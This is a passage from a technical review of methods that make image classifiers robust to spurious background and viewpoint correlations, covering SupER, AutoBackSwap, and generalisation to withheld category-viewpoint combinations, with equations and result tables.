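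Other experiments on Spuco-Animals make it less likely that DAR does better merely because it retrains more of the network. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head updates more parameters than DAR does, but it improved on DFR only modestly. Each simplification of the attention module also lowered accuracy. Retraining more layers had not helped in earlier experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% with a new last layer to 83.0% with a new final block of layers and 77.8% when they retrained the whole network on the balanced set.

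### Where pooling is not the problem

Attention pooling can separate features only if they appear in different places. On a version of Colored MNIST, where the colour covers the digit itself, DAR did about as well as DFR. The same limit should apply to an animal's texture. In CelebA, hair and face overlap only partly, but a person's hairstyle may indicate their sex, so choosing the right location would not remove the context.

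A new last layer can still help when category and context overlap completely, as long as they affect the channels differently. Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours. When the usual colour appeared in 95% of training images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% reached by a network trained without the correlation.

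The diagnosis may also not carry over to vision transformers, which exchange information between locations throughout the network. Karjauv applied the heads of trained ImageNet classifiers to each location separately. Two networks with transformer layers, Swin and MaxViT, predicted the object's class somewhere in the background in about 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, this rate fell to 36–38%, so much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object. In a ResNet-50, the rate started at 34.5% and fell to 28.7%. If a transformer has already mixed object and background at each location, weighting the locations differently will separate the two less well. Some transformers also have no average to replace, because they classify from a single summary vector.

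Chew and Wang tested only convolutional networks. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the heads of both kinds of network and saw no qualitative difference between them. Their best result on Waterbirds, 97.2%, came from ConvNeXt, which averages over locations, so average pooling need not reduce accuracy much when the backbone is strong enough, at least on Waterbirds.

Both DFR and DAR need balanced images. The 1,000 images that Chew and Wang used for Dominoes would contain about ten of each pairing of object and digit, including pairings that are rare in training. This requirement is modest when someone can collect and label such images, but impossible to meet when every category has only one background. Using balanced images also means that neither method, as tested here, had to classify a combination that was new to both its backbone and its head.

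## Training sets in which every category has only one background

When every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird is on land, no loss built from the labels alone can determine whether they refer to the bird or the background. A method needs outside knowledge to tell the two apart. SupER, Liu and colleagues' method, uses the word "bird" to split a network's representation. AutoBackSwap gets this knowledge from a few hundred images on which a person has marked the bird, and moves birds onto other backgrounds before training a classifier.

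### One training set, two tasks

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose that every waterbird in the training set appears on water and is labelled 0, and every landbird appears on land and is labelled 1. If the task changes to recognising backgrounds, with 0 for water and 1 for land, every image keeps its label. The two tasks therefore have the same training set, and an algorithm that uses only the images and their labels will produce the same network for both.

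This limits what any such algorithm can achieve. On a test set of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the correct bird label and the correct background label are opposite for every image. A network that scores 80% as a bird classifier therefore scores 20% as a background classifier, and the average over the two tasks is 50% for any network. If an algorithm does well on one task, something other than the labels must have favoured that task, such as pretrained features or a preference for simple cues.

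When every category has only one background, context labels don't help because they only repeat the category labels. In the idealised version of DecAug with two perpendicular heads, the total loss is about 0.63 when each head reads the correct features. If bird and background match in 95% of images, the loss rises to 0.73 when the heads swap roles and the category head reads the background. If they always match, the loss is 0.63 for both assignments, so training doesn't favour the correct one.

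Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the problem more generally. For a training distribution $p$ with average loss $\mathcal{L}_p$, they consider all the classifiers that fit it almost perfectly:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier can fit the labels equally well. More data from the same distribution can't distinguish them, but a single labeled image of a cow in the desert can, because the two classifiers predict different labels for it.

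DivDis trains several heads that all fit the labelled images but make nearly independent predictions on unlabelled images from the test distribution. The predictions need to be nearly independent because a head that always contradicts another uses the same features. A few labels for images on which the heads disagree then determine which head to keep. In experiments where context and label always matched, DivDis with four such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. The method needs few extra labels, but its unlabelled images must include the pairings missing from the training set, such as cows in the desert.

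### How SupER splits the representation

SupER doesn't need training images of the missing pairings of category and background. It uses outside knowledge of the superclass, a broader category that includes all the classes, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. The superclass is the same for every image, so it can't distinguish the classes, but it does indicate that the label describes the bird rather than the background.

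The encoder, a ResNet-50, turns an image $x$ into a code $z = [z_{\mathrm{rel}}; z_{\mathrm{irr}}]$. The relevant half is meant for the bird and the irrelevant half for everything else, and each has 256 numbers. The encoder is part of a $\beta$-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable pressure towards independent coordinates, which maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

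The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes, $q(z \mid x)$, close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$.

CLIP supplies the guidance. It compares the image with the text "a bird", and the gradients of the similarity score show which locations in the image raise it. Scaled to values between 0 and 1, they form a map $M$. Two heads predict the class, one from each half of the code, and SupER computes similar maps for them, $A_{\mathrm{rel}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{irr}}$. The alignment loss is

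$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}} = \| M - A_{\mathrm{rel}} \|_F^2 + \| (1 - M) - A_{\mathrm{irr}} \|_F^2$$

The second target is the inverse of the map for "a bird" because CLIP handles prompts containing "not" poorly. With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rel}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{irr}}$ for the two classification losses and $w_{\mathrm{rel}}$ for the weights of the relevant head, SupER minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rel}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{irr}} - \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\beta} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}} + \lambda_3 \| w_{\mathrm{rel}} \|^2$$

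At test time the model uses only the relevant head. The outside knowledge enters entirely through $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}}$. Without that term, the objective would not specify which half should encode the bird.

Two of these terms work against each other. By the same reasoning as in Funke and colleagues' proposition, if both heads always predict the class correctly, the two halves must share at least as much information as the entropy of the class label, which is 0.78 bits here. The $\beta$-VAE, however, pushes the coordinates towards independence. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased $\beta$, and this conflict may be one reason for the fall.

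### A theorem on which features to use

Liu and colleagues justify dropping the irrelevant head with a theorem about least squares. There are two blocks of $p$ features each, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. One block generates the label, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The blocks have a correlation of $\rho$ in training and none at test. Suppose that $Z_1$ is the true source. With $n$ training examples, the expected extra error at test is

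$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 R_1}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_{12} = \frac{\sigma^2 (R_1 + R_2)}{n\,(1-\rho^2)}$$

for a model that uses only $Z_1$ and for a model that uses both blocks. To get $R_1$, divide the test variance of each feature in $Z_1$ by its training variance and add up the results. $R_2$ is the same sum for $Z_2$. If all the variances are equal, the ratio of the two errors is

$$\frac{E_{12}}{E_1} = \frac{2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

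Using both blocks gives about 20.5 times the error of using only the right one at a correlation of 0.95, and about 100 times the error at 0.99.

The second part of the theorem covers the case where nobody knows which block generates the label. For example, take one feature per block, 1,000 training examples, a correlation of 0.95, and signal and noise that both have variance 1:

| Features used | Extra error if $Z_1$ is the source | Extra error if $Z_2$ is the source |
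|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ only | 0.001 | 1.904 |
| $Z_2$ only | 1.904 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Choosing the wrong block causes large errors that more data doesn't fix, while using both adds little error. With enough examples, keeping both blocks is therefore the best worst-case strategy. SupER follows both parts of the theorem: it discards the features that the superclass rules out, and its penalty on $w_{\mathrm{rel}}$ encourages the head to spread its weight over the rest. Removing that penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 points.

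The theorem assumes that the network has already separated the two blocks, which is the hard part. It also requires $\rho$ to be strictly between −1 and 1. When every category has only one background and each block encodes just its own label, $\rho$ is 1, so least squares has no unique solution. The theorem therefore covers very strong correlations but not a perfect one, where the superclass is most needed.

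### SupER on missing groups

A version of Waterbirds called Waterbirds-100% has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water in training, while its test set has all four groups. Liu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| GALS | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| CnC | 86.5 | 62.1 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 56.5 |
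| DFR | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| SupER | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| ERM on birds without backgrounds | 85.6 | 83.0 |

GALS also uses language to guide a network's attention. CnC looks for likely exceptions among the training images and brings the features of images from the same class closer together. Both methods, like those that balance or reweight groups, lose much of their accuracy when the training set has no exceptions, whereas SupER loses less than five points. SupER comes within 3.3 points of a network that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the bird alone, so the background may account for little of SupER's remaining error on the worst group.

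The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs in real photographs. In the training set, cats appear on sofas and beds, and dogs appear with two other kinds of object. In the test set, both animals appear with shelves, a new context. In the hardest version, where the training dogs are on boats and surfboards, SupER reached 71.4%, compared with 52.6% for ERM and 59.5% for the next best method.

The results on Spawrious are less clear. On the hardest version, SupER scores 79.9% and CnC 78.7%, a difference of only 1.2 points, with standard deviations of almost five points. The 25.8-point lead that Liu and colleagues report for SupER on this version is over DFR. SupER is more consistent across the six versions, with scores from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 62.5% to 90.0% for CnC. On another dataset, with big and small dogs indoors and outdoors, 5% of the training images break the correlation.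 Group DRO scores 83.8% there and SupER 69.7%, so SupER is no substitute for rare examples and group labels when both are available.

A larger concern is that Liu and colleagues chose the settings using images of pairings missing from the training set. They stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, and the validation set for Waterbirds-100% contains 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water. On Spawrious, they took the validation images from the test groups. They say that SupER does not need group information and that they used worst-group accuracy for a fair comparison. But the weight of CLIP's guidance, $\lambda_2$, ranges from 1 to 80 across datasets, and it's unclear how well one could choose it without any images of the missing pairings.

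### When CLIP is biased or the word is wrong

CLIP itself relies on backgrounds. When Liu and colleagues used it directly to classify the birds, its worst-group accuracy was 41.6% on the 95% version and 47.9% on the 100% version. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was 70.2% and 48.8%. SupER does much better than CLIP, probably because it uses CLIP to find the bird rather than to classify it. Finding the bird does not require knowing whether it is a waterbird, so CLIP's association between waterbirds and water matters less. CLIP sometimes marks the wrong region or only part of the bird. Example maps show SupER correcting some of these errors, though they are only a selection.

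The word used for the superclass can greatly affect SupER's accuracy. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 29.2 points on the 95% version of Waterbirds and by 44.8 on the 100% version. The second drop would put it at about 35%, below ERM. Narrower words had little effect, with "waterfowl" lowering accuracy by less than one point and "songbird" by at most 2.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model could choose the superclass. The one they tried gave "bird" for Waterbirds and "animal" for MetaShift, where "animal" lowered accuracy by 8.3 and 6.3 points on the two hardest versions compared with "a cat or a dog".

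The irrelevant half seems to be useful during training, even though SupER discards its head afterwards. Removing that head's classification loss lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points on the 95% version of Waterbirds, 4.7 on the 100% version and 7.3 on the big and small dogs, but raised it by 1.1 on MetaShift. This is some evidence that giving the background its own features helps keep it out of the category features.

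The superclass can't help when the context is part of the object. For example, in a dataset of faces where the label is age and the context is gender, the superclass "human" covers both. On the unusual pairings of age and gender, SupER scored 62.8%, about the same as CnC (63.1%), while ERM scored 57.0%. For CelebA and Colored MNIST, Liu and colleagues report results for SupER only in combination with JTT, which gives more weight to images that an earlier network misclassified. The combination scored 3.1 points higher than JTT alone on CelebA and 1.1 points higher on Colored MNIST.

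### AutoBackSwap

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, by Cesar Roder and Kajetan Schweighofer, separates the bird from the background in the picture itself. AutoBackSwap has three steps:

1. A small network, the detector, learns to find the object from a few hundred images divided into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each marked as foreground or background. It then processes the whole training set.
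2. A second network, already trained to fill gaps in pictures, paints over the hole that the object leaves in each background.
3. During training, the method pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background, after rotating, resizing and shifting it. A classifier learns from these composites by ERM.

The classifier receives ordinary images at test time, so it doesn't need the detector. For Waterbirds, one person marked the patches on 287 images in a little over four hours.

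This solves the identification problem because each composite keeps the bird's label and discards the background's. The same composites could train a background classifier if they kept the background's label instead. The method also doesn't need context labels, because it takes each background from an image of a randomly chosen class, regardless of the bird being pasted. Bird and background are therefore independent in the composites, so a waterbird is as likely to appear in a forest as on a lake.

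Roder and Schweighofer trained on Waterbirds with and without the 240 images that break the correlation. The first two columns show worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 and the last two for a vision transformer, in per cent:

| | ResNet, with rare groups | ResNet, without | Transformer, with rare groups | Transformer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
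| CORAL | 78.4 | 22.0 | 64.1 | 20.8 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

Removing the rare groups lowers AutoBackSwap's score by only about one point, whereas Group DRO, CORAL and DFR fall below ERM when those groups are missing. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also edits images, but it needs an outline of the object in every training image and adds two losses. AutoBackSwap outperforms it with coarser information on 6% of the images.

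Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. They tuned the other settings partly on worst-group accuracy, but only in the version with rare groups, and then reused those settings. This is stricter than stopping at the best worst-group accuracy, though the tuning still used some group information.

Waterbirds also suits the method unusually well, because its test images are themselves birds cut out and pasted onto landscapes. Spawrious is a fairer test in this respect, since an image generator produced each picture as a whole. In its one-to-one versions, each breed of dog has one main background, and a small share of the images show all four breeds on a common one. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share another two. The pairs of breeds then exchange backgrounds at test. Worst-group accuracies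 were:

| Spawrious version | ERM | Group DRO | AutoBackSwap | CLIP without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 78.0 | 87.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 79.9 |

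AutoBackSwap's gains are still large where ERM does badly, but a gap remains on the hardest version. CLIP does better on that version without any training on the dataset, perhaps because its training images included so many dogs, but the same CLIP model scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds.

Roder and Schweighofer also generated a dataset with four kinds of vehicle in four settings. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, and AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%. With exact outlines in place of the detector, AutoBackSwap reached 90.1%, so imperfect detection lowered its accuracy by about three points.

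Finding the whole object matters more than filling in a realistic background. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background, or with scrambled pixels from it, lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too many patches as foreground did little harm, but marking only patches that lie entirely inside the bird lowered accuracy sharply. One likely reason is that pieces of the bird then stay in the background and reappear behind birds of the other type. AutoBackSwap uses two thresholds to prevent this, a strict one for cutting out the bird and a loose one for removing it from the background.

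### Generating new backgrounds

AutoBackSwap can only reuse the backgrounds in its training set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) generates new ones. Existing models find and outline the object, and an image generator repaints everything around it from a text prompt, such as a description of a misty lake. The method makes four new versions of each training image.

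The encoder then learns from pairs of these versions through a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of the same bird on two backgrounds and pushes apart the features of different birds. Yadav and colleagues then fine-tune the network with group DRO, which requires context labels. On ordinary Waterbirds, which includes the rare groups, their worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, about the same as AutoBackSwap's 93.0%. They did not test the version without rare groups.

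In their experiments, removing the contrastive loss while keeping the same generated images and group DRO lowered the result by 2.9 points, to 89.6%. Other details of training mattered more. Using the same learning rate for all layers lowered the result by 6.7 points, and starting group DRO immediately lowered it by 4.8.

Some of the group labels may also be wrong. Yadav and colleagues write that each generated image gets the context label of its prompt. Two of the four prompts describe land, so there should be about 2,200 waterbirds on land after generation. Their table lists 280, exactly five times the original 56, which is the number we would expect if every new image had kept the context label of its source. If training used those labels, group DRO was run with some images in the wrong groups, and the comparison with and without the contrastive loss might come out differently with correct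 labels.

Unlike AutoBackSwap, this method has results on real photographs. On the MetaShift version where the training dogs are on benches and bikes, it reached 81.7%, compared with 77.6% for SupER on a split with the same image counts. The four-point difference is modest evidence that this method is better, because SupER used no context labels and the smaller test group has only 201 images. On NICO++ photographs of foxes and wolves in autumn scenes or dim light, this method scored 87.4% and DFR scored 87.3%.

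### Does a split help once images can be recombined?

The available results for backgrounds favour recombining images. On Waterbirds without rare groups, AutoBackSwap reaches 92.2% and SupER 79.7%. The two papers used slightly different versions of the dataset, but ERM did worse in Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap experiments, so an easier test probably doesn't explain AutoBackSwap's higher score. AutoBackSwap also outperforms the network that Liu and colleagues trained on birds alone, which reached 83.0%, perhaps because AutoBackSwap also rotates and resizes the birds. On Spawrious, SupER is ahead on four of the six versions, by 15.6 points on the hardest, but its tuning used images from the test groups and AutoBackSwap's did not.

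The theorem of Liu and colleagues suggests why separating category features from background features would help less after recombination. In the recombined images, the correlation $\rho$ between category and background is zero, so the ratio $2/(1-\rho^2)$ falls from 20.5 to 2. Dropping the background features could still halve the error, but the error is already small. Training SupER on recombined images would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

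Training the features themselves to be stable may be more useful when another classifier will later learn from them. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied this case. They found that CLIP's features for a composite image are close to the sum of its features for the object and for the background, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This suggests a way to remove the background. Paste one bird onto $K$ random backgrounds and average the features:

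$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v_{\mathrm{bird}} + v_{\mathrm{bg}}^{(k)}\big) = v_{\mathrm{bird}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\mathrm{bg}}^{(k)}$$

As $K$ grows, the last term approaches a constant that is the same for every bird, and the variance around that constant shrinks as $1/K$. Zaazou and Thomas scale the average to length one and train the encoder to produce the result for that bird on any background.

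They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear head to its features on Waterbirds without rare groups. Worst-group accuracy was above 90%. This is a demanding test of the features, because the head trains on perfectly correlated images and could use any background information left in them. They also trained a control encoder on the same composites to predict the bird type directly. It did worse on the 95% version, even though it had the class labels. So how a network learns from composites can matter, at least when its head trains on correlated data. AutoBackSwap avoids this problem by training the head on composites too.

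When Zaazou and Thomas replaced their targets with two random perpendicular vectors, one for each type of bird, the encoder still reached 90.2% on composites but only 11.7% on a test with real photographs. Perpendicular targets were enough to suppress the background in the composites, but the encoder lost much of what it had known about real birds. With the original targets, one encoder can serve several tasks. Zaazou and Thomas trained one on vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes, then used it for tasks that included them. Their method needs outlines too, but about 50 outlined objects were nearly enough, and rough boxes also worked.

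All these methods depend on the context being outside the object. The AutoBackSwap paper points out that its method does nothing about a context that is part of the foreground. For example, it can't swap a person's gender when the label is hair colour. SupER has the same difficulty whenever the word it uses covers both features, so splitting features inside the network does not yet solve the cases where cutting and pasting fails.

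Image generators may be able to change such contexts. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) groups the training images of each class by their CLIP features, trains a generator to imitate each group, and produces extra images for the small groups. This method needs no outlines or context labels and reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on CelebA. But it can only enlarge groups that already exist, so if the training set contains no blond men, the generator has no such group to imitate.

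*DDB* (2025), an earlier method, also treats hair colour as the category, with gender and hair length as contexts. Yadav and colleagues say it repaints the object and keeps its surroundings. In principle, such a method could create the missing combination by turning a dark-haired man blond, but only if someone has specified that the label refers to the hair.

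## Tests on combinations withheld from training

Cutting and pasting can't change a context that is part of the object. Viewpoint is one such context, because a car has a different outline from the side than from the front. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested networks on withheld combinations of category and viewpoint in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. In their example, the training images show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and the network must then classify a Thunderbird from the side.

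The study, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used no orthogonality constraint. It is still relevant to split representations because one of the designs it tested is the starting point for many of them.

### A grid with missing cells

Madan and colleagues arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for every category and a column for every viewpoint. They first withheld one cell in each row and column. From the remaining cells they chose some to train on, with equal numbers in each row and column. One possible arrangement for six categories is:

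```
                     viewpoint
                 1  2  3  4  5  6
bus              W  T  T  T  .  .
car              .  W  T  T  T  .
helicopter       .  .  W  T  T  T
monster truck    T  .  .  W  T  T
plane            T  T  .  .  W  T
tank             T  T  T  .  .  W
```

T marks the training cells and W the withheld cells, which are used only for testing. Dots mark the remaining cells, which this training set doesn't use. The total number of training images is fixed, so covering more cells leaves fewer images in each.

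These six categories come from iLab-2M, a collection of two million photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The cameras recorded each toy from six directions at five heights. The networks had to predict the category and the direction. Madan and colleagues trained them on 70,000 images and tested them on 8,000 from the withheld combinations.

They made the second main dataset, Biased-Cars, themselves. It contains 15,000 realistic computer-rendered street scenes with five car models and varied lighting, paint, buildings and pedestrians. The viewing direction covers a quarter turn, from front to side, in five bins of 18 degrees. This gives 25 combinations of model and direction, five of which are withheld from training. There are 3,400 training images and 800 test images. Two simpler datasets show the MNIST digits 0 to 8, one in nine positions and the other in nine sizes.

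All the networks started from random weights. The score is the geometric mean of category accuracy and viewpoint accuracy, so 90% on one and 40% on the other give a score of 60%.

### More cells with the same number of images

As the training set covered more combinations, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially on all four datasets. (The paper plots its accuracies but does not tabulate them.) Accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat, because each category came in more varieties, with fewer examples of each. A developer who tested only familiar combinations would therefore prefer the less varied training set, even though it generalises worse to new ones.

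Training on more cells may raise accuracy because it makes some training viewpoint more likely to be close to the withheld one. Madan and colleagues checked this by adding the closest viewpoints first and the more distant ones later, and accuracy on the withheld cells still rose.

They did not rule out another explanation, which is that filling the grid also weakens the correlation between category and viewpoint. Suppose that each of $N$ categories appears from $k$ viewpoints, with the same number of images in every training cell. Knowing the viewpoint then narrows the category down to $k$ possibilities, and the mutual information between the two labels is

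$$I(\text{category}; \text{viewpoint}) = \log_2 \frac{N}{k}$$

For iLab-2M, with six categories and 70,000 training images, the design gives:

| Training cells | Viewpoints per category | Images per cell | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5,833 | 1.58 |
| 18 | 3 | 3,889 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 4 | 2,917 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 5 | 2,333 | 0.26 |

When a training set has missing cells, an object's category can help predict its viewpoint. Madan and colleagues write that it cannot, which is true only of the full grid. Viewpoint is a strong clue to category with 12 cells and a weak one with 30, so some of the benefit they attribute to diversity may come from a weaker spurious correlation. Putting only a few images in each added cell could separate the two effects, because it would add combinations while keeping the correlation strong.

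### Two networks or one

Madan and colleagues also compared two designs for predicting category and viewpoint. The shared design is a single ResNet-18 whose convolutional layers feed separate fully connected layers for each task. The separate design trains one ResNet-18 for category and another for viewpoint.

On combinations seen in training, the shared network was as accurate as the separate ones or slightly more accurate. On withheld combinations, the separate networks were more accurate "by a very large margin". This held on all four datasets and for each of the two tasks individually. It also held with four other backbones on iLab-2M and Biased-Cars. Three intermediate designs shared the first one, two or three blocks of layers and then split into two branches. Accuracy on withheld combinations fell steadily as the split came later.

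Two separate networks have twice as many neurons as one shared network, so Madan and colleagues doubled the width of every layer in the shared network. This made almost no difference. On Biased-Cars, they also compared a shared network four times the normal width with separate networks a quarter of the normal width. The separate pair did much better on withheld cells with an eighth as many neurons. Training the shared layers on one task first and adding the other afterwards didn't bring the shared network up to the level of the separate ones either.

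The category half of the separate design is only ERM on the category labels. Training the same backbone to also predict the context made it worse at recognising categories in withheld combinations. It also did worse on viewpoints between the side and the back of the car, which no training image showed.

On the digits in nine positions, removing the final pooling layer lowered category accuracy on withheld cells to the baseline. Pooling was essential here because it makes the features depend less on where the digit is, although Chew and Wang found that average pooling can also mix an object with its background.

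### Selectivity, invariance and specialisation

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues examined individual neurons in the last convolutional layer. For each neuron, let $a_{ij}$ be its average activation on images of category $i$ from viewpoint $j$, rescaled so that the lowest cell in the grid is 0 and the highest is 1. The neuron's preferred category $i^\star$ is the row with the highest average, $\hat a$. With $\bar a$ for the average over all the other rows, the selectivity to category and the invariance to viewpoint are

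$$S_c = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I_v = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^\star j} - \min_j a_{i^\star j}\right)$$

Swapping rows and columns gives the selectivity to viewpoint, $S_v$, and the invariance to category, $I_c$. A neuron counts as a category neuron if $S_c > S_v$ and as a viewpoint neuron otherwise. Its specialisation score is the geometric mean of the two relevant numbers:

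$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S_c\, I_v} \;\;\text{for a category neuron}, \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S_v\, I_c} \;\;\text{for a viewpoint neuron}$$

Take a neuron with these activations:

| | Front | Side | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tank | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The preferred category is the car, with an average activation of 0.9, and the other rows average 0.15. The selectivity to category is therefore 0.75/1.05 = 0.71. The car's activations range from 0.8 to 1.0, so the invariance to viewpoint is 0.8. The preferred viewpoint is the front, with an average of 0.5 against 0.35 for the other columns, so the selectivity to viewpoint is only 0.18. This is a category neuron with a specialisation score of $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.8} = 0.76$.

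Now suppose cars from behind were withheld from training and the neuron responds to them with 0.1 instead of 0.8. Its selectivity to category falls only slightly, to 0.63, but its invariance falls to 0.1 and its specialisation score to 0.25. Invariance also varied much more than selectivity in the trained networks.

The median specialisation score rose as the training set covered more cells. It was higher in the separate networks than in the shared one, and it fell as the split came later. Accuracy on withheld cells followed the same patterns. In the shared network, about half the neurons were category neurons and half were viewpoint neurons, so the network had partly separated the two tasks by itself, but its neurons were less specialised than those in the separate networks.

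Madan and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Specialisation and accuracy both changed when they varied the training cells and the architecture, but they did not raise specialisation directly, for example with an extra loss, to see whether accuracy also rose. The way specialisation is scored may also produce part of the correlation. The activation grid covers all combinations, presumably including the withheld ones, so a neuron that fails on a withheld cell gets a lower score, as in the example.

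A network can also generalise without specialised neurons. If $a$ and $b$ encode category and context as ±1, neurons that compute $a$ and $b$ each have a specialisation score of 1. Neurons that compute $a + b$ and $a - b$ each score only 0.5 after rescaling, yet a head that adds them recovers the category exactly. The two pairs are related by a rotation, and both are orthogonal. Specialisation therefore depends on how the features align with individual neurons, which a constraint on angles does not control.

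### Designs that branch after a shared backbone

DecAug has two branches on one backbone and splits at about the same point as Madan and colleagues' shared network. Funke and colleagues also use one encoder to produce both codes. Sharing a backbone probably lowers the accuracy of such designs on withheld combinations, before counting any benefit from added constraints. DecAug's results are consistent with this, since its two-headed network did worse than ERM on PACS without the method's other parts, although PACS tests new contexts rather than withheld combinations.

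A constraint might make up for the loss, but Madan and colleagues didn't test one. Their results suggest that a split method needs two baselines: the same network without the constraint, and ERM on the category labels alone. A method that beats only the first may just be recovering accuracy lost by adding the context head.

Branching earlier is not always possible. DecAug's gradient penalty needs shared features, which two entirely separate networks don't have. DFR avoids the problem differently, by having its backbone learn only the category.

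### Autoencoders with excluded combinations

A more direct way to test splitting is to use models trained to keep factors apart. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders on Shapes3D and on dSprites, a dataset of white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position. They excluded some combinations from training and then asked the models to redraw them. On dSprites the three main conditions were:

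| Condition | Missing from training | Share of the grid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Small ellipses in one corner, within one range of rotations | 1 of 243 cells | All models succeeded |
| Recombination to range | Squares in the right half of the picture | About 1/6 | All models failed |
| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half | About 1/2 | All models failed |

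The first condition removes so little from training that a model can succeed by relying on very similar training images. The middle row withholds a combination in the ordinary sense, since training includes squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right. The extrapolation condition tests new contexts.

The models were a plain VAE and versions with stronger pressure towards independent codes, and their disentanglement scores varied widely. Models with higher scores could handle the same conditions as those with lower scores, but they failed differently. When asked for a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. On Shapes3D, models trained without a certain shape in certain colours also replaced the missing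 combination with a familiar one.

Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors, a perfectly disentangled code, as input. The decoder's average error was lower, but it still failed to draw the combinations withheld from training.

Perhaps redrawing an image gives a model too little reason to combine factors. In a further experiment, the model received two images and an instruction, such as to give the first image the shape from the second. This task led to highly disentangled codes without any extra pressure:

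| Condition | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on excluded combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The errors are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. In the range condition, the error on excluded combinations is about seven times the training error.

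Simple algebra shows why even perfect codes are not enough for a decoder. Let $a$ and $b$ each be ±1. Any function of the two can be written as

$$f(a, b) = c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3\, ab$$

Training on three of the four cells gives three equations for four unknowns, so the value in the fourth cell can be anything. If shape and position had separate, additive effects on the picture, $c_3$ would be zero, and a decoder without that term would predict the fourth cell correctly. But the effect of shape on a given pixel depends on where the shape is, so the decoder needs an interaction term, and the training images don't determine what that term should be for squares on the right.

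Classifying an image of a withheld combination is easier than drawing one, because a head that reads only the category code gives the right answer as long as the encoder produces the correct code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) raise the possibility that the earlier failures came from encoders that misplace new combinations.

### Seventeen methods on four datasets

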